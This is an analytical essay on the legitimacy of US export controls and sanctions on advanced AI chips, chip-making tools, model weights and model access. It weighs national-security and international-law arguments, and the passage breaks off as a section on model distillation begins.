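# When Are Export Controls and Economic Sanctions on Advanced AI Legitimate?

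## What the controls are and what it means to call them legitimate

An export control is a rule that forbids sending a listed item, software or technology abroad, or giving it to certain people, without a government licence. States have used such rules for decades on weapons and on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. In October 2022 the United States applied them to the advanced chips that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence, with China as the main target. Since then it has widened the controls, loosened some of them, and twice tried to extend them to the AI models themselves. The Chinese government called the first round "technological bullying" and opened a dispute at the World Trade Organization. US officials describe the controls as a matter of national security. Judging between these views requires knowing what the US restricts, how the restrictions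 work in practice, and what "legitimate" means beyond "lawful".

### Chips, tools, weights and access

Training and running a large AI model mostly involves multiplying enormous grids of numbers. Graphics processing units (GPUs), first designed for computer graphics and games, carry out many of these multiplications at once. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, call them the de facto standard for AI and cite estimates that the computing demand of large models doubles every six to ten months. A developer with weaker chips can still build a good model, but needs more of them or cleverer engineering. According to Bradford, Li and Waxman (2025), in *How Domestic Institutions Shape the Global Tech War*, OpenAI reportedly trained ChatGPT on 10,000 of the most advanced chips of the time, while the Chinese start-up DeepSeek claimed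 to match it with about 2,000 less advanced ones.

The link between these chips and weapons is less direct than the phrase "national security" suggests. Bradford and colleagues point out that the latest US stealth fighter still relies on chips of a type about twenty years old, far behind those in a current iPhone. The US argument for the controls is instead about AI. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs the controls, argued that models trained on advanced chips can improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and surveillance systems. The case for the controls therefore depends partly on a forecast of what AI will do for militaries, and people who doubt the forecast have a reason to doubt the controls.

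A government that wants to hold back another country's AI can act at four points. Two of these are the supply of finished chips and the supply of the machines that make them. The machines may matter more in the long run, since a country that has them can learn to make its own chips. Few firms build such machines, and some cost more than a hundred million dollars apiece, according to *The United States Announces Export Controls* (2023), a note in the *American Journal of International Law*. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced of the machines that use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon.

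The third point is the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make it work. Anyone with a copy of the weights file can run the model on their own computers without the developer's permission, and no government can recall the file. In January 2025 BIS created a licence requirement for the weights of certain advanced closed models, those whose developers keep the weights private. The requirement was part of a wider measure known as the AI Diffusion Rule, and companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). On 13 May, before that deadline, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* recorded. The weights control stayed in the regulations until BIS removed it in November 2026,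 according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The last point of control is access to a running model. A chatbot user receives only answers; the chips and weights stay in a data centre, and the company can end the service within hours. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar the AI company Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Fortune*. Lawyers use "remote access" for both using a model this way and renting chips over the internet, but a customer who rents chips uses a distant data centre to train or run its own models, much as if it owned the hardware.

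### How a US control works

BIS gets its authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. According to the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, the Act authorises the President to regulate exports to protect national security and support foreign policy and economic objectives. An imaginary sale illustrates the steps. A distributor in California wants to send Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, to a cloud company in Singapore whose parent company is headquartered in Shenzhen.

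The distributor first looks up the item on the Commerce Control List, which BIS maintains. Entry 3A090 covers advanced chips, defined by their performance, and the H100 easily qualifies.

The controls also depend on the destination. BIS sorts countries into groups, and the most important here is D:5, which covers countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The chip controls of October 2022 applied only to China. BIS added Macau in January 2023, and in October 2023 it extended the controls to most of three country groups. Singapore was in none of these groups, and BIS did not in practice insist on a licence just because the destination was Singapore until November 2026, when it added the country by name.

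The distributor would still have needed a licence because of who the buyer is. Since October 2023, the requirement has covered shipments to any firm that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever the firm takes delivery. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that BIS confirmed in 2026 that this test still applied, even while it declined to enforce other parts of the AI Diffusion Rule.

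BIS then reviews the application under a policy fixed in advance. A presumption of approval means the exporter can expect a licence, and a presumption of denial comes close to a ban. Case-by-case review leaves the outcome open. Small differences in the facts can change which policy applies to a sale. Under the rule BIS published in the Federal Register (2026) on 15 January, a chip of the H100's power shipped directly from the United States to Shenzhen could qualify for case-by-case review if the exporter met certain conditions. The same chip shipped to the Shenzhen company's subsidiary in Singapore still faced a presumption of denial.

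Export controls also include end-use rules, which require a licence because of what the buyer will do with the item, and end-user rules, which apply to particular parties. Under an end-use rule in force from October 2022, an exporter needed a licence for a chip it knew would go into a supercomputer in China. The best-known end-user rule is the Entity List, a US list of foreign parties to whom exporters may not send controlled items without a licence. In 2025 BIS tried to extend the treatment of listed firms to their affiliates, but it suspended the extension that November through its *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025).

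The system also covers activities and goods that a layman might not think of as exports. US citizens and companies need a licence to support the production of certain advanced chips in China. *The United States Announces Export Controls* reports that many American engineers and executives in the Chinese chip industry resigned or lost their jobs after October 2022. Under the foreign direct product rule, BIS claims control over goods that foreign factories make with US technology, software or equipment.

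The Act exempts BIS from the ordinary duty to publish a draft rule and hear objections before the rule takes effect. BIS has often put chip controls into effect first and taken comments afterwards. It received 43 relevant comments on the October 2022 rule and answered them by topic a year later. One commenter complained that only a small group of specialists could understand the rule. BIS disagreed but simplified the rule. BIS can also act without a public rule by sending a single company a private "is-informed" letter, which tells the company that it needs a licence for named exports. Nvidia and its competitor AMD learned of restrictions on their sales to China in late August 2022, more than a month before the public rule appeared.

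### Measuring a chip

Everything in entry 3A090 depends on a way of scoring chips. BIS calls its main score total processing performance, or TPP, and gives the definition in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-accumulate steps (multiply two numbers, add a third) the chip can in theory perform each second. The formula includes the 2 because chip makers count each step as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS usually equals the "TOPS" or "teraFLOPS" figure in a product brochure. Bit length is the size of the numbers the chip is multiplying. The main threshold for control is a score of 4,800, which a chip reaches if it does 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers or 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. If a chip works at several bit lengths, the highest score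 counts.

Nvidia advertises 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations a second for the H100. That figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut that lets the chip skip some multiplications by zero. BIS counts only dense calculations, which don't use the shortcut. According to a footnote in Nvidia's datasheet, the dense figure is half the advertised one, or 1,979 trillion. Multiplying 1,979 by the bit length, 8, gives the H100 a score of 15,832, a little over three times the threshold.

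Nvidia has redesigned its chips to avoid the control, and BIS has revised the control in response. In 2022 the control covered a chip only if it had both a high TPP and a connection to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia kept the processors almost unchanged, slowed the connection, and sold the resulting chips to China as the A800 and H800. In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection test and added a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. The control can now cover a smaller chip with a TPP of only 1,600 if its performance density is high enough. Nvidia then made the H20, with performance reduced to stay below the new limits.

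TPP also leaves out memory, which strongly affects how fast a finished model can answer its users. The Institute for Progress notes that the H200 has the same processor as the H100 and no higher TPP, but runs models faster because it has more and better memory. BIS has partly closed this gap by controlling high-bandwidth memory separately, and its January 2026 rule set a ceiling on memory speed alongside a TPP ceiling of 21,000.

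### Denying a capability and pressing for a change

Export controls and economic sanctions have different purposes, although they look alike to the target and people often call the chip controls "sanctions on China". An economic sanction restricts trade or finance to punish, weaken or change the conduct of a state, firm or person. An export control is normally used to keep a capability out of someone's hands. One useful test is what would end the measure. A sanction normally comes with a demand, stated or implied, and the target can hope for relief by meeting it. The October 2022 controls came with no such demand. A few weeks before their release, Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said that in certain technologies the country must "maintain as large of a lead as possible", an aim China could not satisfy by behaving better.

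Sanctions and export controls need different justifications. A government that imposes a sanction has to point to something the target did, but one that withholds a dangerous item only has to show that the item would be dangerous in the buyer's hands. It need not accuse the buyer of anything, just as a pharmacist can refuse to sell a poison without punishing the customer.

In practice, export controls and sanctions overlap. When the first Trump administration put the Chinese telecoms company Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, its stated reason was that Huawei had evaded US sanctions on Iran. The measure was an export control, but the stated reason was the kind given for a sanction. A control meant to secure the widest possible lead over a country's whole computing industry is also hard to tell apart from a measure meant to weaken that country. And a government that offers to relax a control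 in return for something else has begun to use it as pressure.

### Lawful and legitimate

A measure is legal if it conforms to the law in force, and legitimate if the grounds for it are good enough that others, including those it burdens, ought to accept it. A measure can be one without the other. From 1990 the UN Security Council kept Iraq under a near-total trade embargo, and the legal basis was about as firm as international law offers, since the UN Charter gives the Council the power to impose embargoes. But Iraqi civilians went short of food and medicine for years, and in 1998 the UN's own humanitarian coordinator in Baghdad, Denis Halliday, resigned in protest. Many people who accepted that the embargo was lawful thought it had become indefensible. NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia in 1999 is the usual example of the reverse. The Security Council had not authorised it, yet the Independent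 International Commission on Kosovo judged it "illegal but legitimate", on the ground that diplomatic options were exhausted and the campaign freed most of Kosovo's people from oppression. Critics dispute both the commission's judgment and the view that the Iraq embargo was indefensible.

With the chip controls, legality is itself two questions. Congress has given BIS very wide powers, so a control can be on firm ground in US law and still break a promise that the United States made to other countries in a trade treaty. Legitimacy takes in more than either. Six conditions recur in the arguments over it, and each makes a question to put to any particular measure:

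1. Does the measure have a legal basis, in the law of the state that imposes it and in that state's obligations to others?
2. Does it answer a wrong, or a threat serious enough to justify it?
3. Have other states agreed to it, or does it enforce a rule that they share?
4. Is it proportionate, so that what it achieves justifies the harm it does, including harm to bystanders?
5. Does the government act in good faith, for the purpose it gives in public?
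6. Does it give reasons that someone outside the government can review?

A measure can do well on some of these and badly on others. The October 2023 rule came with many pages of published reasons and replies to critics. The letter Anthropic received in June 2026 gave no specific details of the security concern behind it, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

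People also disagree about whether a measure must pass all six. Some hold that a state may refuse to sell whatever it likes and is the best judge of its own security, which makes the third question nearly irrelevant. Others accept economic coercion only when it enforces a common rule, and for them the third question matters most. Writers who apply the ethics of war to sanctions put most weight on the second and fourth. Still others argue that those who go without the technology are owed something in return, which the list does not include.

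The controls have been both tightened and loosened since 2022. The order against Anthropic lasted less than three weeks, and the government withdrew it once the company had added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*.

| Date | Measure | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | BIS requires licences for advanced chips, supercomputer parts and chip-making tools going to China | Tighter |
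| October 2023 | BIS closes the A800 and H800 route, covers more countries, and adds the headquarters test | Tighter |
| January 2025 | The AI Diffusion Rule sets up worldwide licensing for advanced chips and a first control on closed model weights | Tighter |
| May 2025 | BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule | Looser |
| August 2025 | The US government agrees to license H20 sales to China in return for 15% of the revenue | Looser |
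| January 2026 | BIS moves the H200 and similar or weaker chips from presumed denial to case-by-case review for China and Macau | Looser |
| June 2026 | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June and lifts the order on 30 June | Tighter, then withdrawn |
| November 2026 | BIS restricts large-scale rental of chips to firms with headquarters in China and other D:5 countries, adds licence requirements for five more countries, and repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the weights control | Tighter on chips, looser on weights |

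## The view that a state may refuse to sell and judge its own security

The most direct defence of the controls is that the US government has authority over what leaves the country. American companies design the chips, and no foreign buyer can insist on a sale. If the government thinks a sale would make the country less safe, it may stop the sale without having to convince anyone else. People who hold this view can accept some of the six conditions, but they think a legal basis and a serious threat are enough. They also think the government defending the country should decide how serious the threat is, because it has intelligence it cannot publish and its own citizens are harmed if it misjudges.

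### The right to stop trading

The legal argument for this view relies on a case Nicaragua brought against the United States in the 1980s at the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states. The United States was arming the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government. It also stopped economic aid, cut its import quota for Nicaraguan sugar by 90 per cent and, on 1 May 1985, banned trade altogether. Nicaragua's lawyers conceded that some of the economic measures were lawful individually, but argued that together they amounted to unlawful intervention.

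Intervention, in this legal sense, means coercing a state over something it has the right to decide for itself, such as its political system or its foreign policy. The International Court of Justice (1986) found that US support for the contras was clearly intervention, but that US economic measures against Nicaragua were not. The Court added that a state may stop trading with another whenever it chooses, unless a treaty or another specific legal duty forbids it. Defenders of export controls now rely on this point.

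Lawyers call a refusal of this kind retorsion, an unfriendly act that breaks no legal duty, such as expelling a diplomat or ending an aid programme. Because retorsion is lawful, a state may use it even if the other side has done nothing wrong. A countermeasure, such as suspending a treaty obligation, would otherwise be unlawful and is excused only as a response to another state's earlier breach.

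Retorsion suits the chip controls because an accusation based on China's military build-up alone would fail. In the same judgment, the Court held that international law sets no limits on a state's armaments except those the state has accepted.

It is less clear how much economic pressure the ruling permits. The Court gave almost no reasoning on the point and ruled only on the measures Nicaragua had complained of. Some international lawyers think harsher pressure would count as intervention if its real aim were to make a country change its political system. Others answer that sanctions make a choice more painful but, unlike an invasion, do not take it away. The chip controls of October 2022 look fairly safe on either view, because they came with no demand and it is hard to name a decision they were forcing on China.

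### Why a lead in chips might matter

A right to refuse does not make every refusal justified. A government that refused to sell insulin could be doing wrong even if it broke no treaty. So people who hold this view add an argument about security.

US officials briefly stated this view in October 2022. According to Bradford and colleagues, they wanted to deny advanced chips to China's broader economy as well as to its military and surveillance systems. A few weeks earlier, Sullivan had said that a lead of a couple of generations in such technologies was no longer enough.

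Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the case at much greater length in January 2025, after DeepSeek released a model that came close to the American ones at a lower cost. Many people took the release as proof that the controls had failed. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and gains if they have fewer chips, which is a reason to check his argument step by step.

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei replied that cheaper training does not make chips less important. Models improve fairly predictably as developers use more computing power to train them. Engineers also keep finding savings, and he guessed that the cost of reaching a given level of ability was falling about fourfold a year. But more capable models are so valuable that developers spend the savings on training bigger ones. He expected AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" to need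 millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and most likely to arrive in 2026 or 2027.

American companies would certainly have the chips. China could not make enough good ones itself, so it would get enough of them only if the controls were weak. Amodei thinks smuggling could not make up the shortfall, because traders can hide a billion dollars' worth of business but not a hundred billion.

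Amodei then compared two outcomes. If China gets the chips, both it and the United States have very powerful AI, and China can probably direct more of its talent and money to military uses. With its large industrial base, it might pull ahead in everything. If China does not get the chips, the United States and its allies are alone at the frontier for a while. Since AI can help build better AI, Amodei said it was possible that they could turn this temporary lead into a lasting one.

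A year later, Amodei argued in *The Adolescence of Technology* that chips and the tools for making them were still "the single greatest bottleneck to powerful AI". He thought China was several years behind in making frontier chips in quantity, and that the decisive period would very likely fall within those years.

Amodei also answered two objections. The first is that nuclear weapons already deter any attack. He was not sure they would continue to, because powerful AI might find ways to locate nuclear submarines or disable the satellites that detect launches. The second is that defences will improve along with weapons, so that drones stop drones and better cyberdefence stops better cyberattacks. He replied that this works only if the defender's AI is about as good as the attacker's, which depends on who has the chips.

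By June 2026 Amodei had a more concrete example. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* cited Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had shown how far frontier AI could threaten banks, infrastructure and other targets through their software. This is good evidence that such models matter for national security, but it does not establish how large a lead a country needs. Amodei addressed that question with a comparison, suggesting that a country three years behind in AI might be like medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War.

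Supporters of the controls also say that a lead gives developers time for safety work. A developer can more easily hold back a model for months of testing if its closest rival is years behind rather than a few weeks. But each month the leader delays for safety reduces the advantage that was supposed to become permanent. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, agrees with Amodei about export controls but thinks such an adversarial framing makes a good outcome less likely, and he objects to what he reads as a commitment to racing.

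The argument depends on how soon transformative AI arrives, and *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, a brief from the International Center for Law & Economics, sets out the disagreement. Withholding chips could matter a great deal if transformative AI is two or three years off. If it is ten or more years off, China will probably have its own advanced chip industry by then, and the controls will have encouraged it to build one.

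Timing also affects how long the justification lasts. In January 2025 Amodei put the critical date at 2026 or 2027, and in June 2026 he still thought it was likely a year or two away. That is a small slip for a forecast of this kind, but if the date keeps moving later, an emergency measure becomes permanent and would need a different justification.

### Acting without a rival's consent

Someone could accept all of this and still want the United States to get other countries' agreement first. Those who defend the state's right to judge its own security reply that if controls were legitimate only with general consent, the governments with most to gain from the technology could veto controls on themselves. China is a permanent member of the UN Security Council and can block any resolution, including one that authorised controls on China. Russia is a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which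 42 states agree by consensus on lists of arms and dual-use goods to control, so it can block additions to those lists.

Delaying controls to negotiate also has drawbacks. Even if the negotiations succeed, the state cannot recover chips that companies shipped in the meantime, and a lead of a few years may be gone before the talks end.

This seems to me a convincing reason not to require the target's consent. It is a much weaker reason to ignore everyone else's.

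The Netherlands and Japan, both American allies, make chip-making tools that China could buy instead of American ones. Those who hold this view reply that a friendly government can also have reasons to stall. ICLE notes that customers in China accounted for 29 per cent of the Dutch company ASML's sales in 2023. Holders of the view want the United States to move first and bring its allies along afterwards. In his June 2026 essay, Amodei proposes something close to this, a coalition of democracies that share chips and tools with each other, deny them to adversaries, and admit more countries as they meet its standards.

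### Treaties, foreign factories and the wish to stay ahead

Defenders of the controls less often mention that the United States lost the Nicaragua case on the embargo itself. The two countries had promised each other freedom of commerce in a 1956 treaty, which either could end with a year's notice. The United States gave notice on the day it announced the embargo. The International Court of Justice ruled by twelve votes to three that the embargo broke the treaty, according to its summary of the judgment, *Case Concerning the Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua*.

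The treaty allowed measures "necessary" to protect a party's essential security interests, but the Court would not let the United States be the only judge of what was necessary. Nicaragua's policies had been much the same for four years, and the judges found no evidence that they had become a threat in May 1985. The United States had refused to take part in this stage of the case, so it was not there to present any. The ruling therefore leaves open how the Court would treat a government that presented serious evidence.

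Defenders of this view can concede that a state is free to stop trading unless a treaty requires it to continue. They reply that a state can leave a treaty if it gives proper notice, and that the security exception in world trade law, unlike the one in the 1956 treaty, refers to what a state itself "considers necessary". But a state that leaves a treaty also gives up its own rights under it, and the meaning of the exception is disputed.

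A second difficulty is that the United States also restricts goods it does not make. Under the foreign direct product rule, BIS can forbid a factory in Taiwan from selling a chip to a customer in Shenzhen. No American is declining to sell anything in that transaction, so the right to withhold one's own goods does not obviously cover it. Defenders of the view reply that the factory relies on American tools and software, and that if the United States may refuse to supply these, it may also attach conditions to their supply. Arms exporters routinely attach such conditions. Poland, for example, needed Germany's consent before it could send its German-made Leopard 2 tanks to Ukraine.

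The reply works well when the factory accepted the condition as part of the purchase, but less well when Washington announces it years after the factory has paid for the machines. The newest controls are even less like an ordinary refusal to sell. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), they restrict remote access to advanced US chips and servers, so they affect customers who never take delivery of a chip.

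The hardest objection is that wanting to stay ahead is different from needing protection. A government that needs protection can say roughly how much is enough. Sullivan's aim of "as large of a lead as possible" has no such limit, and almost anything that makes China richer or more skilled will shrink the lead. When officials also target the broader economy, they lend support to the Chinese government's view that the restrictions are meant to contain China's growth.

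People who hold this view answer that a country's military security depends on how strong its army is compared with the armies it might face, and that if AI speeds up the development of AI, a country that comes second may never catch up. This is a good answer if advantages in AI compound soon. If they do not, controls tied to particular military uses might protect the United States about as well, with less harm to Chinese hospitals and universities.

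Amodei wrote in 2025 that he wanted to prevent military dominance, not to deny China the benefits of AI in science and medicine. Chip controls cannot easily do one without the other, because the same chips serve both military and civilian uses. His coalition proposal moves further from that aim, because it would share AI's economic benefits among members and make it "less and less attractive" to stay outside. A country that wanted to join would have to renounce AI-powered repression, and tying the benefits to this demand brings the policy closer to a sanction. Amodei stresses that each country would keep full authority over its own affairs, and under the Nicaragua ruling states are largely free to choose their trading partners.

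Amodei's argument also differs from the legal one in who may use it. If every state may refuse to sell and judge its own security, China may do so too, and in 2025 it required export licences for several rare-earth metals that foreign manufacturers depend on. Anyone who defends this right has to accept those licences on the same terms as the American ones. Amodei does not have to, because his case rests on the claim that democracies can be trusted with a lead in AI and the Chinese Communist Party cannot. But that claim needs a separate defence, because the right to refuse a sale does not support it.

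## The view that economic coercion is justified only as enforcement of a common rule

If every government may judge its own security, some have far more power to act on their judgement than others. Much of the world depends on chips that American firms design, and few countries have comparable leverage over the United States. A second view, common among international lawyers and governments outside the West, starts from this inequality. Its supporters accept that states sometimes need to use economic pressure, but think it is justified only to enforce a rule that binds both sides.

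Supporters of this view compare economic coercion between countries with justice inside a country. A town would not let its richest resident decide which neighbours were dangerous and cut off their water, even if the resident was usually right. If the town has a rule, a neighbour whose water is cut off can find out what he did wrong and how to get the water back, and he can also use the rule against the rich resident.

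### What counts as enforcement

The firmest authority comes from the UN Security Council. Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, if the Council determines that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, it may order every UN member to cut off some or all trade with the country concerned. Such a decision needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member. It overrides members' duties under other treaties.

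The Council has already used this power in a way that covers AI chips. In December 2017, after North Korea tested a long-range missile, the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2397, which bars all states from selling North Korea machinery in customs categories that include computers and integrated circuits. An exporter who refuses to ship an H100 to Pyongyang is carrying out a decision that China voted for. The Council has not restricted chip sales to China, which could veto any resolution that did so.

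Resolution 1540 comes closer to imposing a general duty to run export controls. The Council adopted it unanimously in April 2004, shortly after investigators exposed the network through which the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan had sold nuclear technology. It requires every state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from non-state actors, such as terrorist groups, and to control exports of related materials, including technology on national control lists that could be used to design these weapons. BIS gives weapons design as one of its reasons for controlling AI chips, so US officials could argue that the controls help carry out the resolution.

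That argument would work for a sale to a terrorist group's front company. It is much weaker for China as a whole, because the resolution concerns non-state actors and leaves states' rights under the nuclear, chemical and biological weapons treaties unchanged. The nuclear treaty recognises China as one of five nuclear-weapon states.

A state can sometimes enforce international law on its own, without a Council decision. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, spent decades drafting 59 articles on what follows when a state breaks that law. The UN General Assembly resolution *Responsibility of States for internationally wrongful acts* (2002) took note of the articles without turning them into a treaty. Courts and governments still treat most of them as customary law, the unwritten law that binds states because they generally follow it and consider it binding.

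Article 22 excuses a breach if it is a valid countermeasure, and Articles 49 to 54 limit what a state may do. With the general articles on attribution, they produce this test:

1. The target state must have broken an obligation that binds it under international law.
2. The conduct must be the state's own. Acts of ministries, police and courts always count. A private company's acts normally count only if the company exercises governmental authority, if it acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, or if the state later adopts the acts as its own.
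3. The injured state may act only against the responsible state, and only to make it stop the breach and repair the damage.
4. The injured state must first demand that the other state comply, give notice of the countermeasure and offer to negotiate. It may skip the notice and the offer if it has to act urgently to preserve its rights.
5. The measure must be commensurate with the injury, and it must not affect basic human rights obligations.
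6. The measure must be temporary and, as far as possible, reversible. The injured state must end it once the other state has complied.

The International Law Commission (2001) explained in its commentary that a state takes a countermeasure at its own risk. If it is wrong that another state has breached an obligation, its own measure is unlawful, however sincere its belief. The Commission also warned that states could abuse countermeasures, and that inequality between states increased this risk.

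Two disputes illustrate how courts judge proportionality. In 1978 France stopped the American airline Pan Am from switching passengers to a different-sized aircraft in London on flights from the US west coast. The United States responded by ordering Air France to stop flying to Los Angeles. An arbitration tribunal accepted this response, although it was harsher, partly because the dispute involved an important principle of air transport policy. In the other dispute, Czechoslovakia diverted the Danube after Hungary abandoned a joint dam project on the river. The International Court of Justice held in 1997 that the diversion was disproportionate, because Hungary still had a right to a fair share of the water despite abandoning the project.

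### The General Assembly and the claim to equality

A majority in the UN General Assembly takes a stricter view, and almost every year it condemns "unilateral coercive measures", the UN's term for economic pressure that states apply without UN authority. The December 2024 vote was 131 to 55 (UN General Assembly, *Human rights and unilateral coercive measures*, 2024). In June 2025 the Assembly voted 116 to 51, with 6 abstentions, to make 4 December an international day against such measures (United Nations, *General Assembly Proclaims 4 December International Day against Unilateral Coercive Measures*). The opponents were mostly rich democracies. *UN General Assembly declares Dec 4 as international day* (News On AIR, 2025) lists the European Union, Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan and the United States among them.

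A separate annual resolution calls on the United States to end its embargo on Cuba, and support for it has fallen quickly. The vote was 187 to 2 in 2024. In 2025 it was 165 to 7, with Argentina, Hungary and Ukraine among the countries that joined the United States and Israel in opposition, according to the United Nations. Global Issues' *Backing for UN call to end Cuba embargo falls to 20-year low* (2026) reports that the vote on 28 October 2026 was 130 to 17 with 25 abstentions, the weakest result in two decades. The fall makes it harder to claim that nearly all states agree, though it does not prove that the governments that changed their votes now approve of the embargo, since governments do so for many reasons, including pressure from Washington.

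These votes do not settle the law, because Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations. They can help to establish a customary rule, but only if states also act as though the rule binds them, and many states that vote for the resolutions use economic pressure themselves. The June 2025 text, as News On AIR described it, urges states to refrain from measures that violate international law or the UN Charter, so a government that believes its export controls are lawful can claim that it already complies.

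China is one of the leading critics of unilateral coercive measures. On 1 October 2026 its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, spoke for 28 countries, including Russia, Egypt and Iran, and called for a complete and unconditional end to such measures. Xinhua's *28 countries call for end to unilateral coercive measures at UN* (2026) reported his argument that the measures interfere in other countries' internal affairs and damage people's rights to health, education and development. China presents its own rare-earth licences as ordinary export controls, not coercion, and US officials describe their chip controls in much the same way.

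The argument from equality does not depend on China's record. Shivam Kumar, a law student at the University of Allahabad, makes it in *Rationed Intelligence* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026). Kumar accepts that states may control their exports and may have real security concerns. He objects that one state has ranked all the others by trust, without their consent, for access to a technology that every economy will need. A country that dislikes its rank has no international court to go to, no right to an explanation and no appeal. Foreign companies obey because losing the American market could ruin them, whether or not any law requires them to.

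Kumar relies on the sovereign equality of states, set out in Article 2 of the UN Charter, and on the right to development, which the General Assembly declared in 1986. If one government decides who gets computing power according to its own security preferences, he argues, it can in effect cancel that right by executive order.

Kumar's main example is weaker than it seems because BIS never enforced the three-tier country system he describes, although it still sorts countries into groups. The legal principles also give his argument less support than it needs. Sovereign equality gives states the same legal standing, but it does not entitle them to the same supplies. The 1986 declaration on the right to development is not binding, and the United States cast the only vote against it. A country can have a right to develop without any particular foreign company having a duty to sell to it.

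The argument is stronger against the foreign direct product rule, which restricts trade between places outside the United States. Many international lawyers think a state has no authority to regulate foreigners abroad in this way, and that doing so interferes with other countries' freedom to set their own trade policy. This problem would remain even if China had acted unlawfully. The International Law Commission accepts that third countries may lose some business because of a countermeasure, but a countermeasure does not excuse a breach of duties owed to them.

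Kumar wants public criteria for access, a say for the countries affected and a way to have decisions reviewed. He admits that such a system would still sort countries, and that the technologically stronger ones would have more influence over the criteria. He considers shared rules better than none, a modest and fairly safe claim, but governments can't use it to decide what to do in the years before anyone agrees on the rules.

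### The missing rule

Anyone who defends the chip controls as law enforcement has to name the law that China broke, and there is no obvious candidate. No treaty forbids a state to train a frontier model, to buy the chips for one, or to use AI in military planning. Treaties do ban some things that AI might help with. For example, China would break the Biological Weapons Convention if it developed a biological weapon, with or without a model's help. But the October 2022 controls rested on a forecast of what AI could do for China's armed forces. The law of countermeasures excuses only responses to a breach, so it cannot excuse the controls if they violate a duty that the United States owes China.

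The gap remains even when Chinese AI contributes to harm. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), the attacker used an open-source hacking tool from China that ran on a DeepSeek model. The attack is a strong reason to worry about openly released models, but it does not make China legally responsible for it, because a stranger's use of freely available software is not an act of the state where a company wrote it.

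One defence in international law, necessity, does not require an earlier wrong by the other state. Under Article 25, a state may plead necessity if breaking an obligation is the only way to protect an essential interest against "a grave and imminent peril", and if the breach does not seriously damage an essential interest of the state to which it owes the obligation. Someone who shares Amodei's view of the next two years might think powerful AI is such a peril. The United States would still have to prove that nothing milder would work, and that access to advanced computing is not an essential interest of China. It would be hard to describe controls that have lasted since 2022, and that BIS loosened in January 2026, as the only way to protect against a grave and imminent peril.

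People who hold the common-rule view can accept all this and conclude that states should write the rule first. Their critics object that a country may suffer the harm while it waits. Resolution 1540 partly answers this objection, because the Security Council created a duty to prevent a danger without waiting for any particular state to do wrong. But that danger came from terrorists, whom no permanent member wanted to arm, whereas the leading powers in AI fear each other.

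### Surveillance in Xinjiang

Some American measures do respond to alleged wrongdoing. In October 2019 BIS put 28 Chinese organisations on the Entity List for their part in the repression of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. Twenty were police bodies and eight were companies, including the camera maker Hikvision and the facial-recognition developers SenseTime and Megvii.

The rules at issue here include the treaties against torture and racial discrimination, to which China is a party. In August 2022 the UN human rights office found that the detentions in Xinjiang might amount to crimes against humanity, a finding China rejects. The conduct of the police is easily attributed to China because they are part of the state. Whether a camera maker's conduct can be attributed to China depends on what the company did and who directed it.

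The victims are mostly Chinese citizens, so the United States is not the injured state in the usual sense. Under Article 48, any state may demand an end to a breach of duties owed to the whole international community. It is less clear whether that state may also take countermeasures. The International Law Commission left this open in 2001, calling state practice "limited and rather embryonic". One of its examples was the trade ban Congress imposed on Uganda in 1978 because of mass killings under Idi Amin. Practice has grown since then, most visibly after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, when dozens of countries that Russia had not attacked imposed sanctions on it.

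The Xinjiang listings fit the common-rule view better than anything else in US chip policy. BIS named the organisations and the conduct, and withholding equipment from the police has some connection to stopping that conduct. But the listings cannot justify the general chip controls, which also apply to Chinese hospitals and car makers that have nothing to do with Xinjiang.

### Distillation and the countermeasure test

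The newest accusation is that Chinese companies copied American models through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends a stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions.

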